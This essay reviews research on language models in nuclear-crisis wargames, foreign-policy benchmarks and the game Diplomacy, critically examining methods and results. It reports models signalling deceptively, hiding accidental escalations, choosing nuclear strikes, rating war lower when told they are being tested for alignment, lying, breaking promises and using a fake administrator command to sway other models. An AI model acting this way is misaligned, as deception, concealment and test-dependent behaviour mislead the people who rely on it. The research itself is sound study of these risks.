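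Some of the worst misjudgments came when a deadline was close. In one 12-turn game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead after ten turns and needed five to win outright. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude inferred that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". Claude considered that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behaviour, but forecast at most a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy major cities and won by knockout. Claude had extrapolated from GPT-5.2's past conduct without allowing for the fact that an opponent about to lose anyway has little reason to hold back.

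GPT-5.2 misread Claude in a different way. Claude often did more than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, apparently without considering that it might be deliberate.

### Signals and deception

Payne argues that Claude's mismatches between signal and action were deliberate. When Claude's action was below 200 on the escalation ladder, it matched the public signal 84% of the time. The action went beyond the signal 70% of the time between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. On Payne's reading, Claude built up trust when little was at stake and exploited it when the stakes rose. Gemini was unreliable at every level. GPT-5.2's actions fell short of its signals more often than they exceeded them.

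Part of Claude's pattern would appear even without a plan. On the turns with the most extreme actions, the signals will usually be lower than the actions because the scale leaves little room for higher signals. The nuclear rungs are also widely spaced, which makes it easier for an action to differ from its signal by more than 50 points.

Calling the gaps deception is also questionable because it is unclear when each side saw the other's signal. Payne's appendix at one point describes signals as something that opponents weigh before they act, but in its detailed account of a turn, each side learns the other's signal only afterwards, alongside the action. If the detailed account is right, a false signal could not mislead an opponent about the current turn and could only affect what it expected later. In the tournament's best-known surprise attack, after 18 turns of mostly restrained play, GPT-5.2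 chose a campaign of multiple tactical nuclear strikes while Gemini was expecting a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2's signal for that turn was the same nuclear campaign, so its public statement was honest, although Payne presents the attack as the exploitation of a reputation for empty threats.

The models' private notes are stronger evidence that they were trying to mislead. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, and Claude wrote that an accidental escalation could serve as cover for a deliberate one. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice, but the notes at least show that the models could work out what an opponent would believe and how to exploit it.

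The game included accidents by design. When a player chose an action at the nuclear level, which starts at 125 with a warning that nuclear weapons are under consideration, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would move the action one to three rungs higher. Only that player was told that the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Models were prompted to consider disclosing the accident to their opponent, but none disclosed it, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Keeping quiet may have helped a player who wanted to look reckless, but in a real crisis it could easily start a war that neither side wants.

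### Nuclear weapons and concessions

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached rung 450 or higher, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. But two of the rungs above 450 are threats, so the count would include a model that threatened to destroy cities without having fired anything. In the one game where neither side reached 450, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither copy went beyond the first nuclear warning.

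All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the scenario about a feared first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Claude often threatened all-out nuclear war but never started one.

The threats usually failed. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 25% of 268 cases. Explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that" worked about as often, in 27% of 285 cases. Claude's 34 warnings were hardly more successful than GPT-5.2's 241.

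Eight of the 30 rungs were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. When models de-escalated, they did so by attacking less. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". It is less puzzling given that the side on the lower rung loses territory, so a concession mostly helps the opponent. But a capable negotiator might still have tried one, if only to see whether the other side would reciprocate. The scoring rule makes it impossible to tell whether the models judged concessions useless or never seriously considered them.

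### A comparison with students over two rounds

A month after Payne's tournament, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of MBA students who had played four simulations at American universities. Three were about international tensions, in the Middle East, around Taiwan and in the Arctic, where the United States and the European Union disagreed over Greenland, and the fourth was about the response to a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, each from a list of three to six options. The wildfire simulation had one round and the others had two.

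In the first round, Gemini 3 made the same choice as the students in 54% of decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 53%, ChatGPT 5.2 and Mistral 3 in slightly less than half, Qwen 3.5-Plus in 32% and Grok 4.1 in 25%. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. This was no better than chance, since picking at random from lists of three to six options would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time.

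Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated. A simpler explanation is that the models lacked information the students had. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. The published prompt requires a model to decide for all the actors in both rounds in a single answer, so a model given this prompt chose its second-round actions without knowing the results of the first.

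All six models and the students took more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students may have been responding to events. If the models were given no new events, their shift looks more like a general assumption that crises get worse.

Solopova and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the reasons that models gave for their choices. The most common main reason, in a little over a third of cases, was "strategic stability and de-escalation", and they conclude that the models' reasoning is cooperative and risk-averse, with little adversarial thinking. But their instructions to GPT-4o included deterrence, signalling to adversaries and the balance of power in that category, so a hawkish argument for deterring China over Taiwan could have been classified there too.

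Agreement with students is a weak standard. The students were not professional strategists, nobody established whether their choices were good, and there is no figure for how often two groups of students would have agreed. The comparison shows only that some models start with tendencies similar to those of educated amateurs.

### Benchmarks of preference

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, asked eight models for recommendations in the same 400 expert-written scenarios, covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All eight also treated some countries differently from others. The benchmark measures the models' preferences, not the quality of their advice.

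*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a successor from August 2026, focuses on nuclear policy and tests newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) started from 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the danger. They asked each version five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models.

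In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended a strike in even 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear weapons featured in almost every game of Payne's tournament, but some of this difference arises because each game involved many choices, about 31 on average counting both players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, almost half of all games would include at least one. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the models and tasks being different. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation in the benchmark. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 450 or higher in 86% of its tournament games, where opponents fought back. A model's answers to single questions may therefore not reliably predict how it would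 play a game.

A model's recommendation is a poor guide to how it would answer the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24% of cases, a model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers, and for DeepSeek that figure was 42%. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison, but the inconsistency is still evidence about judgment. An adviser who recommends a nuclear threat one day and advises against it the next, with the same briefing, is unreliable whichever answer is right. However, a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear strikes most often.

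The inconsistency also affects how much weight to give the comparison with students, which covered 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second. Some of the disagreement between the models and the students may be due to chance and would change if the researchers ran the models again.

Recommendations depended heavily on which country the models were advising. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences could reflect prejudice or knowledge of the countries' policies. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of answers on behalf of China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the nation's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike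 had less effect, significantly increasing the nuclear share for three of the models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

A model may be forceful in a crisis but not on other issues. Claude was restrained on escalation but refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than most of the other models. Gemini refused in 69% of cases. When asked whether a country without nuclear weapons should try to get them, every model answered no at least 99% of the time.

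Some of the refusals over arms control may have occurred because models could choose only between cooperating and not cooperating. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" added and asked models that chose it what they would do instead. On arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions, as a diplomat probably would.

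## Does escalation in wargames come from the model or from the game?

Nuclear weapons played a much larger part in Payne's tournament than in models' answers to the single questions that Jensen and colleagues asked. Models may lean towards force because of the text they learned from or the training that followed. Or games may push any player towards force through the goals they assign, the moves they list, their deadlines and their scoring. A ministry that wants AI advice would want to know which explanation is right, because it can replace an aggressive model, but a badly posed question could get a dangerous answer from almost any model.

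### A crisis that stayed calm until one side had a goal

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. AI players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. In a second version, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

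League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot separate the explanations. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since Payne's players had a contest to win and chose from a list of moves. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

The players in the third version probably still wrote their own moves. If so, models can choose a nuclear attack even when no menu offers it. Having it on a menu isn't enough to make them choose it, either. In Rivera and colleagues' game, models could launch a nuclear attack on every turn, but most did so rarely or never when the game started peacefully. The assigned goal is therefore a more likely cause than the menu.

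Even so, the goal does not fully explain the escalation. "On its terms" does not mean "whatever the consequences", and a player with that instruction could have threatened, bargained or reported that the goal was out of reach. If a model starts a nuclear war over a border when asked to win the dispute, that is evidence about its disposition.

Menus may still distort choices in smaller ways. In Jensen and colleagues' test with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, and 40 times across all four of the benchmark's subjects. In 28 of those 40 cases, at least one of two reviewers judged the model's own proposal closest to the listed option it had usually picked before. Of the other 12 proposals, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. The listed options seem to have changed the answers only a little, but the effect could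 be larger in a long game, where a concession missing from the menu on one turn also affects the next.

### What the models have read, and what came after

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the models' training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are about threats, commitment and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in the training text.

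According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on Rivera and colleagues' experiment, told Politico, "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," a hawkish American general. She and her team also suspect that the escalation comes from the training text, since crises that end peacefully leave less to write about, but she said that nobody really knows the cause.

The explanation is plausible, but neither Panda and Reddie nor Schneider's team tested it by changing a model's training data. It also does not easily explain why models differ so much, since their developers probably all used much of the same published writing on strategy.

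Later training could account for some of those differences. In a brief on Rivera and colleagues' experiment, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that GPT-4-Base, the most escalatory model, was the only one not trained on human feedback. But it had not learned to follow instructions either, so some of its nuclear strikes may have come from confusion. Payne, by contrast, suspects that human feedback can itself produce some escalation, which Panda and Reddie find reasonable. Settling the matter would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in this training.

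### One game, nine models

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a preprint by Rian Touchent, has the clearest evidence that the model and the game both matter. In Touchent's contest over oranium, the model advises Alpha, the side with nuclear weapons, and decides only the last of ten rounds. The first nine are scripted, the weapons are armed, and Alpha's leaders expect it to win. Touchent varied how much of the oranium each side held and asked each model 30 times per version. These are the rates at which five of the nine models launched when the prompt was in English:

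| Model | Alpha losing, 10% to 55% | Level, 30% each | Alpha winning, 55% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When Alpha is ahead, it can secure victory without launching by choosing level 8, because Beta can't go above level 8 and gains oranium only by going above Alpha. Opus never launched in this position, possibly for this reason, while GPT-5.2 launched every time.

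How much of this behaviour comes from the game depends on the model, so a single overall share would mean little. Opus's behaviour depended almost entirely on the position, while GPT-5.2's didn't change with it. GPT-5.2 was passive in Payne's open-ended games, so it isn't simply an aggressive model. Touchent told every model to win, so the experiment can't show how often they would have launched without that instruction.

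### Small changes to the prompt

Touchent was mainly interested in the effect of language. In Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% to 17% when the sides were level and from 40% to 0% when Alpha was ahead. When Alpha was losing, it fell only from 97% to 90%.

To test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered, Touchent used the version in which Alpha is ahead and told Sonnet to write all its analysis in either English or Japanese. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, it launched 80% of the time when it reasoned in English and 7% when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. This would support the training-text explanation, because the rules and the goal were the same throughout.

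Switching the prompts from English to French or Portuguese raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's nuclear launch rate from 53% to 100% in the same position, while switching to Japanese lowered it to 13%. Differences in how French and English writers view nuclear war seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, and slight differences in meaning may have contributed. Five of the nine models showed no clear effect of language.

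In the same experiment, adding an instruction to reason in English to a prompt already in English raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the crisis was unchanged. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, that models change their decisions when researchers reword a prompt or simply run it again. Inconsistency can also be mistaken for aggression. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek was one of the two models that chose nuclear options most often, but 78% of its nuclear answers were to prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

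Adding one sentence to a prompt can change which facts appear to affect a model's answers. For the preprint *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Each scenario set five factors to high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Chupilkin used all 32 combinations, ten times each, with and without the opening sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

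The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. They did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths overall.

Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were faking. Mentioning human values may work as an instruction to be humane, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those words from the effect of "tested". Still, a model that recognises a wargame as a safety test may behave better than it would when advising a ministry. A model could also behave worse in a game than in real use. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about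 nuclear use.

Users can take advantage of this sensitivity to reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, ten times for each change. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, and asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, cut it by up to 48%.

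Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, but a preprint that tested one small model is weak support for that conclusion. The countries still escalated on average, though less. The temperature result may also partly reflect the scoring, which weights nuclear strikes so heavily that even a few random choices of extreme actions raise the average a lot. The experiment also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a prompt that made a model give way to everybody would look like a success.

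*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, a preprint by Adl and Williams (2026), reports that roles and framing matter within alliances too. Eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Escalation here is much milder than nuclear war and includes economic pressure and aggressive statements. In English, it made up 10.7% of actions in the basic version, 28.6% when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion, and 10.9% when it emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. The paper lists the coercive and legal framings as separate conditions, and the legal version's rate is almost the same as the basic rate, which gives little support to Adl and Williams's interpretation that legal framing can offset coercive framing. Casting Russia as a spoiler lowered escalation from 22.2% to 16.1%, the opposite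 of what their theory predicted.

These figures need more caution than the others because some of the data did not come from language models. Adl and Williams classify 317 of the 2,572 English games as generated by a stand-in program and another 70 as uncertain in origin. The number of observations in their main analysis shows that they kept all of these games. None of the Danish or Chinese games clearly came from a language model.

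### Do these games say anything about war?

Panda and Reddie's more basic objection is that wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure, and a game between language models produces data about language models. Much of a wargame's value lies in the discussion afterwards, when players explain what they were thinking. They call it a "category error" to treat a game between models as evidence of how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would unfold. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that models lack the grudges and forgetfulness of human players, and sees little sense in using models as players unless they are going to replace human decision-makers.

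Panda and Reddie are right about what the games can show, and Payne's tournament does not predict what a president would do. But models could affect a crisis without replacing human decision-makers. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. A commentary from the European Leadership Network also expects people to keep the final say, and calls for wargames to find out where AI influence on them is dangerous. Finding that out requires data about language models. League and Dawson also want AI systems in wargames, to reproduce the part they will play in real decisions.

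Most of these experiments cast the model as the leader or ask it for a single choice, whereas a real adviser answers questions from people who can argue back. In *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) call for more research on the safety and explainability of AI in such games. Before a wargame with AI players influences policy, its designers could also write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence that outsiders can check. It would have to show that the game's conclusions hold when the model, the wording of the prompt or the goal changes. None of the games described here has passed all three tests.

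### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would vary the goal, the format of the moves and the model independently. Each player would either set its own aims or have orders to settle the dispute on its terms, and would either pick moves from a menu or write its own. With six models, that makes 24 combinations. Every model should face the same opponent. Otherwise, a calm model might look aggressive because its rival provoked it. In the free-form games, raters who don't know the player's orders would have to judge how severe each move was.

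Distinguishing a 20% rate of nuclear use from a 40% rate takes about 80 games per combination, by the formula used for the trial of campaign advisers. Showing that the goal raises one model's rate by that much and leaves another's unchanged takes about 140 per combination, or 3,360 games in all. Payne ran 21 games, and his models wrote about 37,000 words per game. At that length, the larger experiment would produce around 125 million words, which is well within an ordinary research budget. The games should also use several different crises and several wordings of each, or the result might depend on a single phrase.

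People are harder to recruit. Lamparth and colleagues assembled 48 teams of experts. If 24 teams played with the goal and 24 without, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 40 percentage points. Even a rough comparison would be valuable, because League and Dawson note that wargames give human players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. Much of the escalation would be attributable to the game if experts with Red's orders also turned to nuclear weapons, and to the models if the experts found an alternative and the models did not.

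## How well do language models play Diplomacy?

The board game Diplomacy avoids some of the problems with simulated crises. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so nobody has to judge what a move led to, and it has strong human players to compare an AI with.

In Diplomacy, seven players run the great powers of Europe in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet. The first player to hold 18 centres wins. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Combat uses no dice. Every unit has a strength of 1, and each unit that supports it adds 1. Suppose France wants to move its army in Burgundy into Munich, where a lone German army stands. If France attacks alone, the strengths are equal and the attack fails. If Italy's army in Tyrolia supports the attack, France has 2 against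 1, and the German army must leave. So France needs Italy's support, but Italy is free to break any promise to give it. Italy may have promised the same army's support to Germany, and France will find out only when the orders are revealed.

### Cicero

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an AI agent built at Meta. Programs had mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves, but in Diplomacy self-play can produce habits that make no sense to a human ally. Meta's team therefore also used records of 125,261 games people played online, about a third of which included the players' messages.

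Cicero's planning module used the board and the conversations so far to predict every player's moves, balancing how good each move was against how often people made it. It then chose Cicero's best orders given those predictions. It also picked orders for each player Cicero was talking to, choosing the ones that would help Cicero most among those the player might plausibly accept. A small language model wrote messages to fit both sets of orders. If Cicero was Austria and wanted Italian help in Bohemia, for example, the model would ask Italy for support there and perhaps offer something in return. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or were strategically unwise. Cicero revised the plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version when time ran out.

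Cicero entered an online league anonymously and played 40 games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Cicero won nearly all of its two dozen games with people in a study by Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, even against top players. But it persuaded and deceived less than the human players did, although much of the press coverage had credited it with a gift for negotiation and trickery. The researchers asked the human players for their planned orders before any talks and had them mark messages they thought were lies. They then compared the planned orders, the messages and the final orders to see whether a message had changed anyone's mind and whether the sender had kept a promise. The other players could reliably tell that Cicero was an AI. Some of its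 honesty was by design, since it based its messages on the orders it planned to play.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. Copies that discussed concrete moves finished with about 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference within the margin of error. By comparison, copies playing France finished with 2.8 more centres than copies playing Russia. Copies of the same program may have little useful information to exchange, so talk could matter more in games with people. Still, Cicero evidently owed most of its success to its tactics. It is weak evidence about language models because its planning module chose every move and its language model only put the plan into words.

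### General-purpose models

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness, software that lets an ordinary language model play the whole game, negotiating and choosing orders, with no special training. The AI conference AAAI published the work in March 2026.

The harness describes the board in text. For each territory, it lists the neighbouring territories, the nearest foreign units and the routes to them, the nearest supply centres the player doesn't hold, and the legal moves. The model also receives recent orders and their results, its current goals, a private diary, and its rating of each rival on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, which it updates after each round of talks. The software therefore provides some of the information that a person would have to work out from the map. Even so, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders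 as invalid.

For the benchmark, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model. The games ended in 1925 if nobody had won by then, and the score was:

Game score = last year survived + supply centres held + years left when the model won (if it won)

The published scores make sense if years count from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with only its three original centres scores 25 + 3, or 28. One that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10, or 53.

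OpenAI's o3 came first with an average of 41.2, followed by Moonshot's Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The weakest of the 12 models in the published table, Gemma 3 12B, scored 29.4, barely more than France scores if it never moves. The order of the top six models is uncertain, because they are within about three points of one another and each score has a margin of error of about that size. Since any win is worth at least 43 points, o3 must have failed to win some of its games, even against six copies of a weak opponent. Duffy and colleagues tested the models only as France, which may be the easiest country to play, judging by its advantage in the Cicero games.

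### How much the prompt matters

Under the original instructions, many of the models mostly held their positions. Mistral-Small, another small model, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, which wastes most turns in a game about taking territory. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, making them more aggressive each time. In the last version, they claimed that holding had a 0% win rate and told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's rate of holding fell to 24.1%. With the same prompts, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from 3 games out of 10 to 9, an improvement that luck alone would produce only about 2% of the time.

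Much of this improvement seems to come from a greater willingness to attack, since a model that can win nine games when told to attack already had the ability. But the new prompts also gave more examples of how to write support orders, and a larger share of the attacks succeeded, so the models probably learned something too. The benefit might be smaller against opponents who punish reckless attacks.

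Stronger models also respond to prompting. In *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025), an essay for the technology newsletter Every, a member of the team writes that more aggressive prompts turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". Claude Sonnet 4 played well without them. A ranking based on one plain prompt may therefore put a capable but passive model below a weaker one that attacks by default.

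The best advice to put in a model's prompt may come from studying how a model's play changes during training. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy by rewarding it mainly for gaining supply centres. They identified habits that changed during training, such as building coalitions and trading favours, and wrote ten of them into the prompt of an untrained copy. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper gives a probability of 0.6% that chance would produce such a gap, but that figure matches a calculation for 20 games with each prompt, and only ten were played. With ten, the probability is about 6%, so the result is promising but not firm.

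Training went wrong in two runs. In the first, the reward included a tiny bonus for each message, and late in training the model began sending duplicates. In the second, performance stalled, apparently because the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. Poor results in these games can come from trouble using the software as well as from poor strategy.

### Does negotiation help the models?

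Being able to send messages may have handicapped some of the strongest models. When Duffy and colleagues had o3 and Kimi-K2 play the benchmark again without messages, o3's lead grew from 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance, to 3.1. In the games with messages, o3 had stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as its armies grew. Duffy and colleagues suspect that it was reluctant to take territory from them. They did not test whether the increase in o3's lead could itself be due to chance.

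*SPIN-Bench* (2025), a separate set of planning and social reasoning tests, supports the same conclusion. When the researchers allowed negotiation, OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview ended up with far fewer supply centres, while other models lost less. Being able to write a good diplomatic message therefore did not guarantee that a model would benefit from sending it. The models mostly proposed deals that benefited both sides, which may have hurt them in a game that only one player can win. A simpler possibility is that long conversations distract a model from its orders.

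### Replaying key moments

Researchers can replay a moment in Diplomacy under different conditions, which they can't do in real politics. Duffy and colleagues save the game at an important moment, change one thing, and replay that single phase 30 to 120 times. This takes about one-eightieth as much text as the same number of full games, and a large experiment can cost less than $10.

The researchers also used replays to study persuasion. Turkey faced six powers that all regarded it as an enemy, and had one phase of talks to improve relations. They told the model playing Turkey which method to use: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake command from an administrator that the recipient must obey. In 20 trials of each method, the fake command worked 31% of the time and lies 11%. Apologies also did clearly better than reason, empathy or fairness.

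This doesn't show that lying is the best diplomacy. Mistral-Small played all six of the other powers, so the experiment mainly shows what can deceive one small model. An experienced human player presumably wouldn't be fooled by the fake command. Success meant only that a power stopped labelling Turkey an enemy, and that power could still invade. Each replay covers only one phase, so it can't show whether a lie that works in spring harms the liar by autumn.

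### Promises and betrayals

To see how often models keep their word, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out France's promises in eight games per model and check them against the orders that followed. These are the shares of promises that each model broke:

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack, or to protect | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
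| To stay out of a conflict | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| To join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| To support a unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence that models understand strategic trade-offs, because they keep promises that barely restrict them and break those that limit their options. Errors in writing orders could also explain it. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correctly written order for the right unit, and models often get those wrong. GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so the table includes mistakes as well as deliberate betrayals. The check on GPT-4o's reliability was also weak, because the researchers only compared its verdicts with each other at three different settings.

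Individual games offer clearer cases of betrayal. Playing as France, Kimi-K2 threatened Devstral-Small's Italy with "a French boot on your throat" unless it withdrew its armies. Italy complied fully, and France invaded anyway. Kimi-K2 was meek against o3. Playing as Turkey, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city, and o3's Russia went on to eliminate it. In its last message, Turkey offered Russia useful information about Italy. Duffy and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that Kimi-K2 assesses its opponents, but two games with different countries and positions can't establish that, and o3 may have been better at intimidation.

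The team had already shown such behaviour publicly in June 2025, when it streamed matches among 18 models. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes how o3 schemed and manipulated, Claude often chose peace over victory, and DeepSeek's R1 told a rival, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." According to the makers' summary on Product Hunt, also titled *AI Diplomacy*, o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing.

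These are anecdotes that the organisers picked partly because they are fun, but one measurement fits the account of Claude. As most models gained supply centres, they rated the other powers as increasingly hostile, and Claude Opus 4 was the exception. Refusing to betray anyone is usually poor strategy in Diplomacy, because only one player can win outright and the game ends for good. A real foreign minister deals with the same neighbours for years, so it is often wise to keep a promise that a Diplomacy player would break.

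### Which tactics go with success?

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied which negotiation tactics are associated with winning in human games. They had a language model label the messages in about 4,000 games for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring, and voicing personal thoughts. They then compared each player's use of the tactics in a game year with the supply centres the player gained that year.

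All eight tactics correlated positively with gains. Discussing concrete moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport, at 0.20. These correlations are modest, and even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers who held the same number of centres.

The tactics may not be what helps players succeed. A player who is doing well has more allies to talk to and more moves to discuss, so success could lead to more use of the tactics. Keen players may also both write more and play better. This explanation is likely because every tactic, including apologies, is correlated with success.

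Li and colleagues then gave three small models the situations from 1,000 of the human negotiations and had them write the next reply. Magistral, the largest of the three, came closest to the human mix of tactics. An 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to imitate R1's reasoning was furthest from it, and differed most in how much it discussed moves and shared information. All three models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on messages from players who were gaining ground brought the models closer to the human mix. Nobody tested whether the retrained models won more games, and Cicero beat people while negotiating quite differently from them.

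### Human opponents and newer models

None of these experiments with general-purpose models included strong human players. The first version of the harness paper lists human opponents as future work, and the organisers planned their next public event, a September 2025 tournament, for people to write prompts for AI players rather than play against them. A high score in the harness therefore shows that a model can beat other language models, often small ones. The model could still play far below the level Cicero reached in 2022.

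Results for newer models are scarce. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, an undated ranking of 15 models, puts Gemini 3 Pro first with 60%, o3 and Grok 4 Fast next with 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. CodeSOTA doesn't explain what the percentages measure. If higher percentages mean better play, they suggest that the models of late 2025 were hardly better at Diplomacy than o3, which came out in April of that year. But the ranking includes no model from 2026, and it lists GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, which may explain its middling score of 54%.

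### What the board leaves out

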